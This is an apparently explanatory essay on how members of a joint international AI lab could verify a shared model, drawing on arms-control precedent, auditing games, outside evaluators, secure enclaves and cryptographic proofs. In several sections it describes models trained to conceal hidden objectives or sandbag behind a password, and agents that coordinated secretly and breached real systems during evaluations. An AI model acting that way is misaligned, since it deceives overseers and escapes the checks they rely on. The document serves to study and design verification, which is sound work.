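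Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, where spies could see it, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly because they would have found its stores of war material nearly empty. France would then have had reason to doubt the British promise to defend it.

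The most useful precedent for a joint lab comes from the Cold War. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually decided that they could not accept such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. In the treaty they signed in 1987, the two sides settled for inspections at a single production facility, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but revealed nothing about the design of the others.

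The theory's inventors chose these cases, and each arms race had other causes too. Coe and Vaynman do address the main rival explanation for Iraq, that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran, and report finding no support for it in the captured records. The missile treaty also shows that the ceiling depends partly on what governments believe. Soviet leaders dropped their objections after deciding that their generals were mostly trying to avoid embarrassment.

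Missile inspectors could look at a crate without learning how to build what was in it. A joint lab has a harder task, because the file that holds the evidence about a model's behaviour is also the one a thief would want.

### The same problem with AI

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the online journal War on the Rocks, applies the theory to AI. Daley imagines a treaty under which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Inspectors would check the number of chips, how they are connected and how busy they are. They could use the same information to work out how fast the other side can mobilise its computers and which sites do military work.

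Daley expects each improvement in monitoring to make the next one harder to agree on. Better software extracts more from a given set of records, so the inspected state hands over less. The inspecting state then has more doubts and asks for more access, while domestic opponents of the treaty cite every remaining doubt as proof that nobody can verify it. He recalls that in early 1963 Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty to accept, not findings from seismology, and that year's treaty left out underground tests.

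His remedy, filterability, is that a monitoring channel should carry the answer to the agreed question and let the inspected side check what else went through it. He calls it a conjecture that this can be achieved against a determined state. Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, published in the Texas National Security Review, had already identified part of the difficulty. To prove that a sensor collects only what the treaty allows, its owner may have to reveal how the sensor works, which is often secret too.

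A joint lab has one advantage over Daley's two rivals, because its founders could agree before they have a model on how much doubt they will tolerate.

### Black-box access: asking the model questions

With black-box access alone, an inspector can learn how well the model finds software flaws or answers questions about pathogens, how often it refuses, and whether its advice on a trade dispute changes when the countries swap roles. But the inspector can miss a great deal if someone has trained the model to hide something.

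#### Searching for a planted secret

Researchers use auditing games to study what inspection can find. One group plants a secret in a model and another group looks for it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model with a hidden objective to four teams of people. Many chatbots learn partly from a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers in place of human judges. Marks's group trained their model on documents describing about fifty strange biases in reward models, such as giving higher scores to answers that end with a film recommendation. They then trained it to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams found the objective.

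Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the secretive model from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Before they trained it to conceal its objective, an automated questioner could easily get it to confess. Afterwards it almost never confessed, even when the questioner had been told the secret. They also tried to get the information indirectly, by having the model write the user's side of a conversation and by having it continue a text about an assistant's odd behaviour. Both methods failed, although Marks's group had obtained relevant information with them in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples.

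*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 models for auditors to practise on, because results from one model with one secret prove little about other models. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours, planted in one of two ways, and was trained in one of two ways not to confess it. One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, which is close to what members of a joint lab would fear from their host. An AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 made 16 attempts to identify each model's hidden behaviour with each set of tools. It could make up to ten guesses per attempt, and an attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

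| Tools added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| White-box steering of the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| A helper model that gets it to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that gets it to continue raw text | 58.0% |

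The three best tools don't require access to the weights, but they do require more than the chat window an ordinary customer sees, because the inspector has to submit large quantities of raw text outside the usual conversation format. A treaty that simply promised members "access to the model" might leave them with only the chat window, the top row of the table.

In one of the 14 behaviours, a model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the helper model made such a model write users' messages, it wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. Following this hint, the agent found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another, which had learned the behaviour in a different way. A model that favoured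 the host's officials might be detected in the same way.

The agent succeeded less often when the behaviour was better hidden. Against models that had learned the behaviour from example conversations and had received the stronger training against confession, it succeeded in 22.2 per cent of attempts on average, and no tool raised the rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. A host that wanted to plant a bias would presumably train its model this way. However, Haiku is a weak investigator by late-2026 standards, and human inspectors with months to work might do better. The researchers also warn that behaviour planted through brief extra training may be easier to find than behaviour that emerges gradually.

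#### Models that recognise a test

Inspectors also want to know what a model can do, but a model may perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. In a joint lab, the host could train the model to do badly on tests of, say, weapons knowledge, show the members the results and keep the full ability for itself.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested this situation. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, doing badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits such as overusing double negatives. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 working hours to identify the sandbagging models. It could question the models and study their internal activity, but could not train them. It classified one of the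 five correctly, missing one sandbagging model and accusing all three honest ones.

Questioning failed because the red team had trained the sandbagging models to copy a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, so the transcripts contained nothing unusual. The experiment had only one blue team and ten models across the practice round and the final, so it gives no reliable error rate. It does show that a developer who intends to deceive can make a capable model look weak. Because the red team deliberately trained the models to sandbag, the experiment is a better stand-in for a dishonest host than for sandbagging that arises by accident.

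A model could also sandbag without anybody intending it. Taylor and colleagues point to earlier studies in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. Inspectors' questions differ from ordinary use because they arrive in batches, cover suspicious subjects and often have clear right answers. Inspectors could make the tests resemble real work by building them from records of what members' staff ask the model. But inspectors could then see those records, and a government might not want its partners reading its questions.

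### What leaves the building as text

Black-box access leaves the weights in place, so it appears to give little away as long as text output is limited. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. A single stream of text at 400 bytes a second, about a hundred tokens, would take roughly 79 years to carry that much data. A custodian who lets out only text and keeps drives away from the machines therefore blocks the quickest route for theft, but a thousand simultaneous streams could carry the same amount of data in about a month.

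But somebody can copy the model's abilities without its weights through distillation, in which a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. The strong model's abilities took a great deal of computing to develop, but the second model can learn them by imitating the step-by-step solutions in its answers. The second model also starts with general knowledge of its own, so the examples only have to teach what it lacks. It ends up with quite different weights but much the same behaviour.

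Two of the auditing experiments relied on this. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of their models on example conversations written by a version of Claude. Each of these models learned its behaviour from 3,000 conversations that showed it and 3,000 of ordinary chat. At an illustrative 8,000 bytes per conversation, the set would come to 48 megabytes, which the 400-byte stream would deliver in about 33 hours. In the British experiment, the red team transferred a weak model's pattern of mistakes to stronger models by training them on its outputs. The transfer worked better when the training used the weak model's probabilities for every possible next word, not just the word it chose.

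Neither experiment copied a broad new skill. Expertise in finding software vulnerabilities is harder to pass on than a quirk, and a capable recipient would probably need far more examples to learn it. If it needed a hundred times as many, one stream would take about 139 days and ten streams about two weeks, which is still well within the reach of a member with a legitimate account.

This suggests rules for black-box inspection. The custodian can cap how much text each inspector receives, withhold the probabilities, and keep transcripts on site so that inspectors take home only scores and a few agreed examples. These rules would hinder inspectors little, since *AuditBench* let its agent write only 25,000 tokens per investigation. They matter more for a member that uses the model every day, because millions of ordinary answers are more useful for distillation than a week of tests.

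Inspection also leaks information to the host. A member that tests the model's knowledge of nerve agents has to write questions that distinguish real expertise from textbook chemistry, and those questions reveal what the member's own specialists know. A host that sees the questions in advance can also train the model to pass.

### White-box access: looking inside

A model passes each word through many layers of calculation, and every layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. White-box tools read or alter these activations. A probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to activations to detect something such as deception. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into features that people can often label, such as "criticism of government". Steering adds numbers to the activations to push the model's behaviour in some direction.

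These tools have found things that questions did not. When Sheshadri and colleagues could not get their replica to admit its objective, they found a feature that became active whenever the model exploited one of the scorers' preferences, whether by recommending a film or by needlessly quoting a country's population. The same feature responded to the documents that had taught the model the objective. They do not know whether this clue would have led an auditor to the objective without prior knowledge of it.

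In *AuditBench*, white-box tools raised the average success rate only from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, and lowered it by three to four points on models with stronger training against confession. An agent that gets noisy clues can waste time on them, and models under honesty steering often admitted to faults they did not have. More data therefore does not guarantee a better inspection. Inspectors also need experience with the particular model, which visitors from a member state would lack on their first day.

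The British game gives a stronger reason for white-box access. Probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models but also flagged honest ones. In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. Training on one correct worked example from a test fully restored the performance of every sandbagging model. The team still classified only two of the five correctly, because training improved some honest models too. These errors matter less to a member worried about a dangerous ability, because it needs to know what the model can do after a little training, which a thief would also do, and does not have to settle whether anybody was cheating. Taylor and colleagues caution that models whose underperformance is controlled by a password may be easier to restore than models that underperform for reasons of their own.

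#### What the inspector could take away

Activations take up far more space than text. A model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes a number, would generate 2 megabytes of activations per token, against about 4 bytes of text. The activations from half a million tokens, the length of a few novels, would fill 1 terabyte, as much as the weights. They would presumably also be better material for distillation than answers alone, because they record the model's intermediate steps. The custodian should therefore let the inspectors' software run beside the model and release only its conclusions. This is practical, since several of the *AuditBench* tools needed activations from just 50 prompts. The inspectors would have to trust the custodian's machines or find a way to check them, for example with sealed hardware.

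Each time inspectors train the model, they create another complete set of weights to secure, and that version may no longer refuse harmful requests. The custodian could run the training for them and erase the result afterwards, with a witness from each side. The inspectors need to supply the worked example and see the new scores, but they don't need to hold the weights.

White-box work also tends to expose the model's architecture, which is another secret. Anyone who labels activations by layer learns the number and size of the layers. As RAND noted, a thief needs the architecture to use stolen weights. The tools might work with arbitrary layer names, but this would slow the inspectors down and hide little from an expert.

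### Training records: finding where a behaviour came from

An inspector who reads the training records can find things that neither questioning the model nor examining its activations reveals. The secrets in the auditing games all came from training material. In half of the *AuditBench* models the source was a set of 40,000 invented documents about a fictitious AI system, and in the replica it was a collection of texts about scorers. An inspector who searched the training files for unusual material would have had a good chance of noticing either source. The records for the British sandbagging models would also have shown training on deliberately wrong answers.

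Records also help with behaviour that nobody planted. If a model learned to flatter officials because human reviewers rewarded flattery, the reviewers' scores will show it. Checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, let an inspector find when a habit first appeared and what the developers were doing at the time.

Records also have weaknesses as evidence. A frontier model's training data is too large to read in full, so inspectors have to sample or search it, and a search finds only what they thought to look for. The host could also leave out the one batch of documents that mattered. To rule this out, the members would need proof that these records and no others produced these weights. Some behaviour also cannot be traced to a particular source, because it comes from many ordinary examples in combination.

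The records give away more than the other kinds of access do, and limiting bandwidth doesn't help because a person can memorise the essentials. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, the records have the lowest ceiling on openness. A member's inspector who learns which data mixture worked, and which expensive experiments failed, can save a national lab months of effort. The sensible response is to let inspectors ask questions about the records without browsing them. An inspector could ask whether the training data contains material about a certain treaty and what share of it takes the host's side, and a joint team could run the search and report the figures. Like the missile sensor, this method answers an agreed question, but inspectors would lose the chance discoveries that come from browsing.

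### When the test is the accident

Dangerous abilities are hard to measure safely. To find out what a model can do, testers usually switch off its outer safeguards and give it tools, and a test of hacking skill also requires a target system. If the test environment has a gap, the model may get out through it while trying to complete the task.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 was such a case. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, described it in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents that should have been unable to communicate had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation scored them. Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured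 evaluations (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions an intrusion into an Australian government website and a lawsuit in which California's attorney general alleges 80 incidents of "loss of control" at OpenAI, a figure no court has yet examined.

These were the developers' own tests, run by their own staff. In a joint lab, nine governments might each want to run such tests with software the custodian had never seen. Separate programmes would mean securing nine test environments instead of one. A single shared testing site with no physical connection to outside networks would reduce the risk, but members would have to compromise. Each member wants to keep its test questions from the lab so that nobody can prepare the model for them, while the custodian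 has to know what is running in its own building. The custodian could inspect the test software for anything that reaches outside and leave the questions sealed until the test begins.

### Outside evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026 the leading American AI companies promised a new form of access close to what a member state would want. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the idea the same day and spoke of "employee-like access". On 29 September both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that provides for outside auditors or evaluators.

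Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. Its reasoning resembles Coe and Vaynman's. The company wants to be accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. It therefore shows the material to evaluators, who report their conclusions.

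The terms of METR's access to Anthropic are more specific than anything in the proposals for joint labs. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto findings about risks and incidents, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators on lower tiers get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on the lowest tier, reviews a single chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish.

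The right to object publicly would suit a joint lab well. If the host withheld a document, the inspectors could tell their governments that something was missing and how serious they thought the gap was. Without that right, an incomplete report could look complete.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at the company, studying whether models try to subvert the methods developers use to align and control them. Part of the work is to check whether training rewards such behaviour and whether anyone could detect it in a model's reasoning. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a plan for its staff to spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire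 will analyse models during training, and METR will examine alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. ITPro quotes OpenAI as offering checkpoints, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs.

Critics think this falls short of the September promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. If an employee not on a list of approved contacts approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations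 and notes that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but concludes that the arrangement does not amount to employee-level access. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Staff contacts may matter as much as technical access. An inspector who can read every file still has to know which ones to open, and staff can tell them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. In a joint lab, an engineer from the host state might run a greater risk by talking to a foreign inspector, since the host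 could treat the conversation as espionage. The founding treaty would have to protect such conversations explicitly.

These programmes had hardly begun by late November, so they show what companies will agree to but not yet what evaluators will find. The companies also choose their evaluators. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. The members of a joint lab would appoint their own inspectors and could give them a legal right of entry, which no evaluator at a private company has.

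METR does not build frontier models and has no army, so it would gain little by misusing what a company shows it, and the company can show it a good deal. An inspector sent by a government may report to an intelligence service or a national AI programme, so the host would have reason to show that inspector less. Coe and Vaynman suggest one way around the trade-off, a third-party monitor that sees everything and reveals only whether a state has complied. A joint lab could hire an organisation like METR for that role, with the members choosing it and paying for it together.

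Inspection by a third party can fail. A member may suspect that the third party would keep quiet about the host's violations, and the host may suspect that a member's spies have joined the third party's staff. The UN inspectors in Iraq were meant to be neutral, but the CIA reportedly worked from inside their teams.

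## Checking a model through sealed hardware and cryptographic proofs

Engineers have tried to replace the third-party inspector with a machine that takes in both sides' secrets and reveals only the answer to one agreed question. Nuclear weapons scientists have worked on such machines the longest.

### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Suppose a state has agreed to dismantle a warhead and shows inspectors a sealed container. The inspectors need to know that a real warhead is inside. Plutonium gives off gamma rays and neutrons, so a detector beside the container could confirm that plutonium is present, but the full measurement would also reveal details of the warhead's design. An information barrier is a closed box that holds the detector and a small computer. The computer compares the measurement with agreed thresholds, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and lights a green or red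 lamp without showing anyone the measurement.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such devices in a project called the Trilateral Initiative, and in 2000 American scientists demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos. Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. In an exercise two years later, Norway played the nuclear state and Britain played the inspectors, with a radioactive cobalt source in place of a warhead. No treaty has yet relied on such a device to confirm that a container holds a warhead.

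Both sides have to trust the box. The host may suspect that a box built by the inspectors stores or transmits the measurement, and the inspectors may suspect that a box built by the host turns on its green lamp whatever it measures. The two sides can design the box together, make several identical copies, and let the inspectors pick some at random to take apart at home. The box that measured the warhead has to stay with the host, because it may still hold the secret measurement.

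Simple electronics are easier to inspect. Kütt and Glaser described a prototype built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, in *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). They reasoned that the processor's designers could not have planned to subvert a warhead inspection decades later. A laboratory can examine the 6502's few thousand transistors one by one, whereas Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion.

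Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014), in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, proposed an inspection that never records the secret. They borrowed the idea from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. The inspectors first need a reference warhead they trust, such as one they picked at random from a deployed missile. The host then sends neutrons through the reference and the warhead under test, and detectors behind each one count the neutrons that arrive at each spot. Before the test, the host loads the detectors with counts that complement what a real warhead would let through.

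To illustrate with invented numbers, a real warhead might let 300 neutrons through at some spot. The host preloads the detector there with 700, so it ends up at about 1,000. The host does this for every spot, so the inspectors see about 1,000 everywhere and learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets 400 neutrons through would show 1,100. The host could try to hide this by preloading 600 for the fake, but the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind which warhead. Half the time, the set made for the fake ends up behind the real warhead and shows 900. After ten rounds, a cheating host has about one chance in 1,000 of going undetected. In 2016 a team that included Glaser and Goldston tested the method on arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes.

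The method shows only that two objects are the same, so if the reference is a dummy, another dummy will match it. Checks on AI models have the same limit.

### Running secret tests on a secret model

For AI models, the closed box is a secure enclave, a part of a chip meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The chip can also produce a remote attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests a lab's model inside an enclave. A joint lab could follow the same procedure in four steps, each of which gives someone a chance to cheat.

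The lab commits to a model by giving the members a hash of its weights, a short value that changes if even one bit of the file changes. The members cannot recover the weights from the hash. If the lab swaps the file after learning what the tests are about, the new file will not match the hash. But a dishonest lab could hand over the hash of a tamer model than the one it really uses, and the members could not tell at this stage.

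The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying both, and each side checks that statement against the published image before sending anything. Whoever controls the chip maker's signing key could forge the statement. In the prototype the chip maker was Amazon, and the other main suppliers of such hardware, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are also American. If the United States hosted the joint lab, the other members would have to consider whether the US government could order one of these companies to help it cheat.

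Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the evaluation on hardware from several makers, so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to corrupt every maker to fool everyone. But each enclave also holds the weights and the tests, so breaking any one of them would leak both.

The lab encrypts the weights and the inspector encrypts the tests, and only the enclave can decrypt them. The inspector could hide instructions in the test program that read the weights and leak them through the score. A score between 0 and 100 with two decimal places can carry about 13 bits, so copying a one-terabyte model this way would take some 600 billion runs, but a single score is enough to reveal how many layers the model has. Both sides should therefore read the test program in advance and keep only the questions secret. The lab also has to limit the number of runs,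 because an inspector who submits a one-question test learns whether the model got that question right.

An enclave hides the test questions from the lab's staff but not from the model. A model that recognises tests and underperforms on them, like the models the British red team prepared, would still do so inside an enclave.

The enclave signs a statement linking a single score to the fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the statement in a log. The rules would have to require the enclave to log every run, because a lab might otherwise repeat the tests and publish only its best score.

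Because of this secrecy, the inspector does not see the transcripts. In the prototype, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 57.4 per cent when the researchers left out the answers that their software could not read. An inspector who received only the first number might mistake a formatting problem for ignorance, which in a test of weapons knowledge would make a dangerous model look safer. The agreed output should therefore also include the number of unreadable answers, and perhaps a few sample transcripts that the lab has approved.

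#### What it costs

The prototype's enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. The same model on an ordinary AI chip produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12 per 100,000, so the enclave was about 48 times as expensive. Most of that gap arose because the prototype ran on general-purpose processors, which cost $2.61 per 100,000 tokens even without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect an overhead as low as five times on AI chips that have their own enclave mode. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) quotes a measurement on the H100 in which enclave mode reduced output by 15.4 per cent when the chip served one request at a time and by 2.9 per cent when it served 64 at once.

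Even the slow prototype would be fast enough for inspectors. One *AuditBench* investigation of 25,000 tokens would take nearly four hours on it, compared with about two minutes on the ordinary chip. Memory is a harder limit. The researchers had to compress the model to four bits per weight to fit it into the enclave, and the compressed version scored 51.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 58.9 per cent for the full version. Their protocol lets an enclave certify that the compressed file came from the original, but the two models still behave differently, and members care about the one that people will use. A frontier model also needs many chips working together, and in 2025 the researchers noted that enclave mode on AI chips did not yet support this.

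OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for auditing data and models without seeing them, has run an enclave pilot with the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for the model and the questions, so nobody had much reason to attack it. Pilots and prototypes like this show that the software works, but not whether it would withstand an attack by a government that wants the contents.

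### Proofs that do without trusted hardware

Song points out that attestation moves trust from the company running the model to the chip maker, its firmware and its protection against eavesdropping. A zero-knowledge proof removes that dependence. The lab runs the model on its own machines and proves mathematically that the weights it committed to produced a given answer to a given question. Members can check the proof on an ordinary computer without having the weights.

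Running a model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose the lab claims that table A times table B gives table C, and each has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation would take a trillion small multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random list of 10,000 numbers, r, multiply B by r, multiply A by the result, and check whether the answer equals C times r. That takes 300 million multiplications, and a wrong C will almost never pass, because the lab had to commit to C before it knew r.

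Proof systems for language models apply the same principle with more elaborate checks. The lab commits to every intermediate value of the calculation, and random challenges test whether the values fit together. The challenges come from a hash of the lab's commitments, so the lab cannot choose convenient ones. The lab also mixes random numbers into everything it discloses to keep the weights hidden.

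#### The largest model so far

In November 2026 Anthropic, with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, published FlashProve, which appears to have produced zero-knowledge proofs for outputs of the largest model yet. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, so proving its outputs takes much less computation than its size suggests.

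| System | Largest model | Hides the weights | Proving time on one chip | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | Yes | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | The whole calculation, with some approximations |
| *Seal, Then Sample* | 70 billion | No | 1,259 seconds | 5 of the model's 163 blocks |
| Sable | 32 billion | No | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | Every generated token |
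| FlashProve | 400 billion | Yes | 223 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | By default, one token per request |
| Song's FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion with full checks | Yes, but the formal argument is incomplete | 450 seconds for one reply | A random sample of the calculation |

The figures for zkLLM and FlashProve come from Solberg's (2026) comparison in *Sable*. Those for the 70-billion-parameter model come from Song, and *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes that result as a single run. The teams used different chips and proved different things, so their times cannot be used to rank the systems.

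FlashProve's proof for one request is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 21 seconds on a single thread. Before the first request, the lab must commit to the weights, which takes 39 minutes, and it can use that commitment for roughly 16 million requests. Measured per chip, proving takes about 72 times as much work as running the model, and 94 times in the least favourable test.

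That overhead would be prohibitive for a public service but manageable for an inspection. At FlashProve's 110 tokens a second, one H100 would need about 26 hours to produce proofs for 10,000 questions of 1,024 tokens each. The proofs would fill about 190 gigabytes, and a computer with 24 threads, each checking a different proof, could verify them all in two and a half hours. Checking one token per request is enough for multiple-choice questions answered with a single letter, but far from enough for a test of hacking skill, in which the model writes thousands of tokens and uses tools.

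#### What the proofs leave out

The lab has to run the model on each question to make the proof, so it sees the questions. It can't fake the answers, because it committed to the weights first, but it can train the next model on the questions. A member that wants to keep its questions secret would therefore prefer the enclave, while one that distrusts the chip makers would prefer the proof. Members could use both, with published questions for the proofs and secret ones for the enclave.

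A proof also needs exact arithmetic. Ordinary AI software rounds numbers in ways that can change with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once, so proof systems define an exact integer version of the model, which does not always agree with the original. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the team scored 192 replies generated by ordinary software, and none matched the integer model's first choice at every position. FlashProve can also check every token against a looser standard, but this gives weaker assurance. In Solberg's system, the integer version of a 32-billion-parameter model picked the same token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions and ran about as fast as ordinary compressed models for a single user. A lab could therefore serve the integer version to everybody and accept some loss of quality.

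Proofs without zero knowledge gradually leak the weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 of his proofs would reveal a closed model completely, so he recommends the system for auditing open-weight models. An inspection with 10,000 questions, proved one at a time, would produce more than half that number. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a much faster check. It commits to the calculation in about 6 milliseconds and then opens a small random part of it, whereas zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. But the opened part includes some of the weights, so a joint lab using this method would gradually reveal them.

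FlashProve's developers used Lean, software that checks mathematical arguments, to prove that their protocol is sound, but that proof does not cover the program that implements it. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic will not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, and no formal tool has checked the program that makes the proofs. Ticong adds that the project's page describes it as an unmaintained research artefact. A government would want its own specialists to write a verifier before relying on its proofs.

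### Whether members use the model that inspectors tested

An evaluation is no use to members if the lab tests one model and serves another. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the enclave that answers users loads the signed test results and compares the fingerprint of its weights with the one recorded there. It does not start if the two differ. Each answer comes with a statement linking the model, the question, the reply and the test score. This would make the check routine, but the joint lab would have to serve every user from enclaves.

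With proofs, a lab could serve the model on ordinary machines and prove only a sample of its replies. Proving one reply in a hundred would still add roughly 70 per cent to the computing bill at FlashProve's overhead. Members could catch more fraud by choosing the replies themselves, because the most likely fraud in a joint lab is giving a slanted model only to certain officials, which a random sample of all traffic would mostly miss. If the host slanted one in every hundred replies to a member's trade ministry, and the ministry demanded proofs for 300 of its replies picked at random, it would have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one slanted reply, provided the host did not know in advance which replies the ministry would pick.

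Song's own system would not serve this purpose at its default settings. It checks random parts of the calculation so that the lab can keep using its ordinary software, and it accepts a reply even if just under half of the calculation or of the generated words break the rules. This catches a provider that saves money by serving a smaller or more compressed model, but it could miss a host that changes a single sentence to influence a negotiation. Song describes stricter thresholds, but lowering the threshold from a half to a tenth would need more than six times as many samples, and the computation required grows roughly in proportion.

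The fingerprint should also cover the hidden instructions that most services add to every conversation. A host could insert a line telling the model to favour the host's position on tariffs, and the fingerprint of the weights would still match. The commitment in Song's scheme therefore includes the hidden instructions and the rule for picking each word. A joint lab could do the same and let inspectors read the instructions, which take up a few pages and are much less sensitive than the weights.

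A host might also occasionally refuse to supply a proof and blame a rounding error. Song warns that such refusals can be genuine and can leak information, because whether an honest lab can produce a proof may depend on the hidden calculation. The members would have to agree in advance how many failures would count as a violation.

#### A fingerprint says nothing about behaviour

ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* suggests that a regulator could require a company to prove that it serves only approved models, without the regulator seeing the weights. Someone still has to decide which models to approve. A model with a hidden loyalty to the host would still have a valid fingerprint, and the members would receive valid proofs that its slanted advice came from that model. Like matching a warhead to a reference, matching a model to its fingerprint extends the findings of an earlier inspection to the model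 in use, so it can be no more reliable than that inspection.

An accurate score has a similar limit. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write that even when states can confirm that a model scored below some threshold, they need a separate analysis of whether the threshold addresses the danger. Members could use a cryptographic proof to confirm the model's score on a chemistry quiz, for example, and still not know whether a low score rules out the danger.

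Fingerprints also go out of date whenever the lab changes the weights. Even a slight change to fix a harmless bug produces a completely different fingerprint, and the old test results don't apply to the new file. Comparing the two fingerprints doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed. Members would need a rule for which tests the lab repeats after each update, and a lab that updated its model every week would probably want to automate those tests.

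### What physical access does to an enclave

An enclave is supposed to keep secrets from the owner of the machine. In 2025 several groups of academic researchers showed that this protection may fail when the owner can open the case. With inexpensive equipment, they read or altered data inside enclaves on Intel and AMD server processors. One group's attack, TEE.fail, recovered keys used to sign attestations, which let the group forge convincing attestations for software that was not running. The attack also undermined the enclave mode of Nvidia's AI chips, which depends on the processor beside them. Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to stop attackers with physical access.

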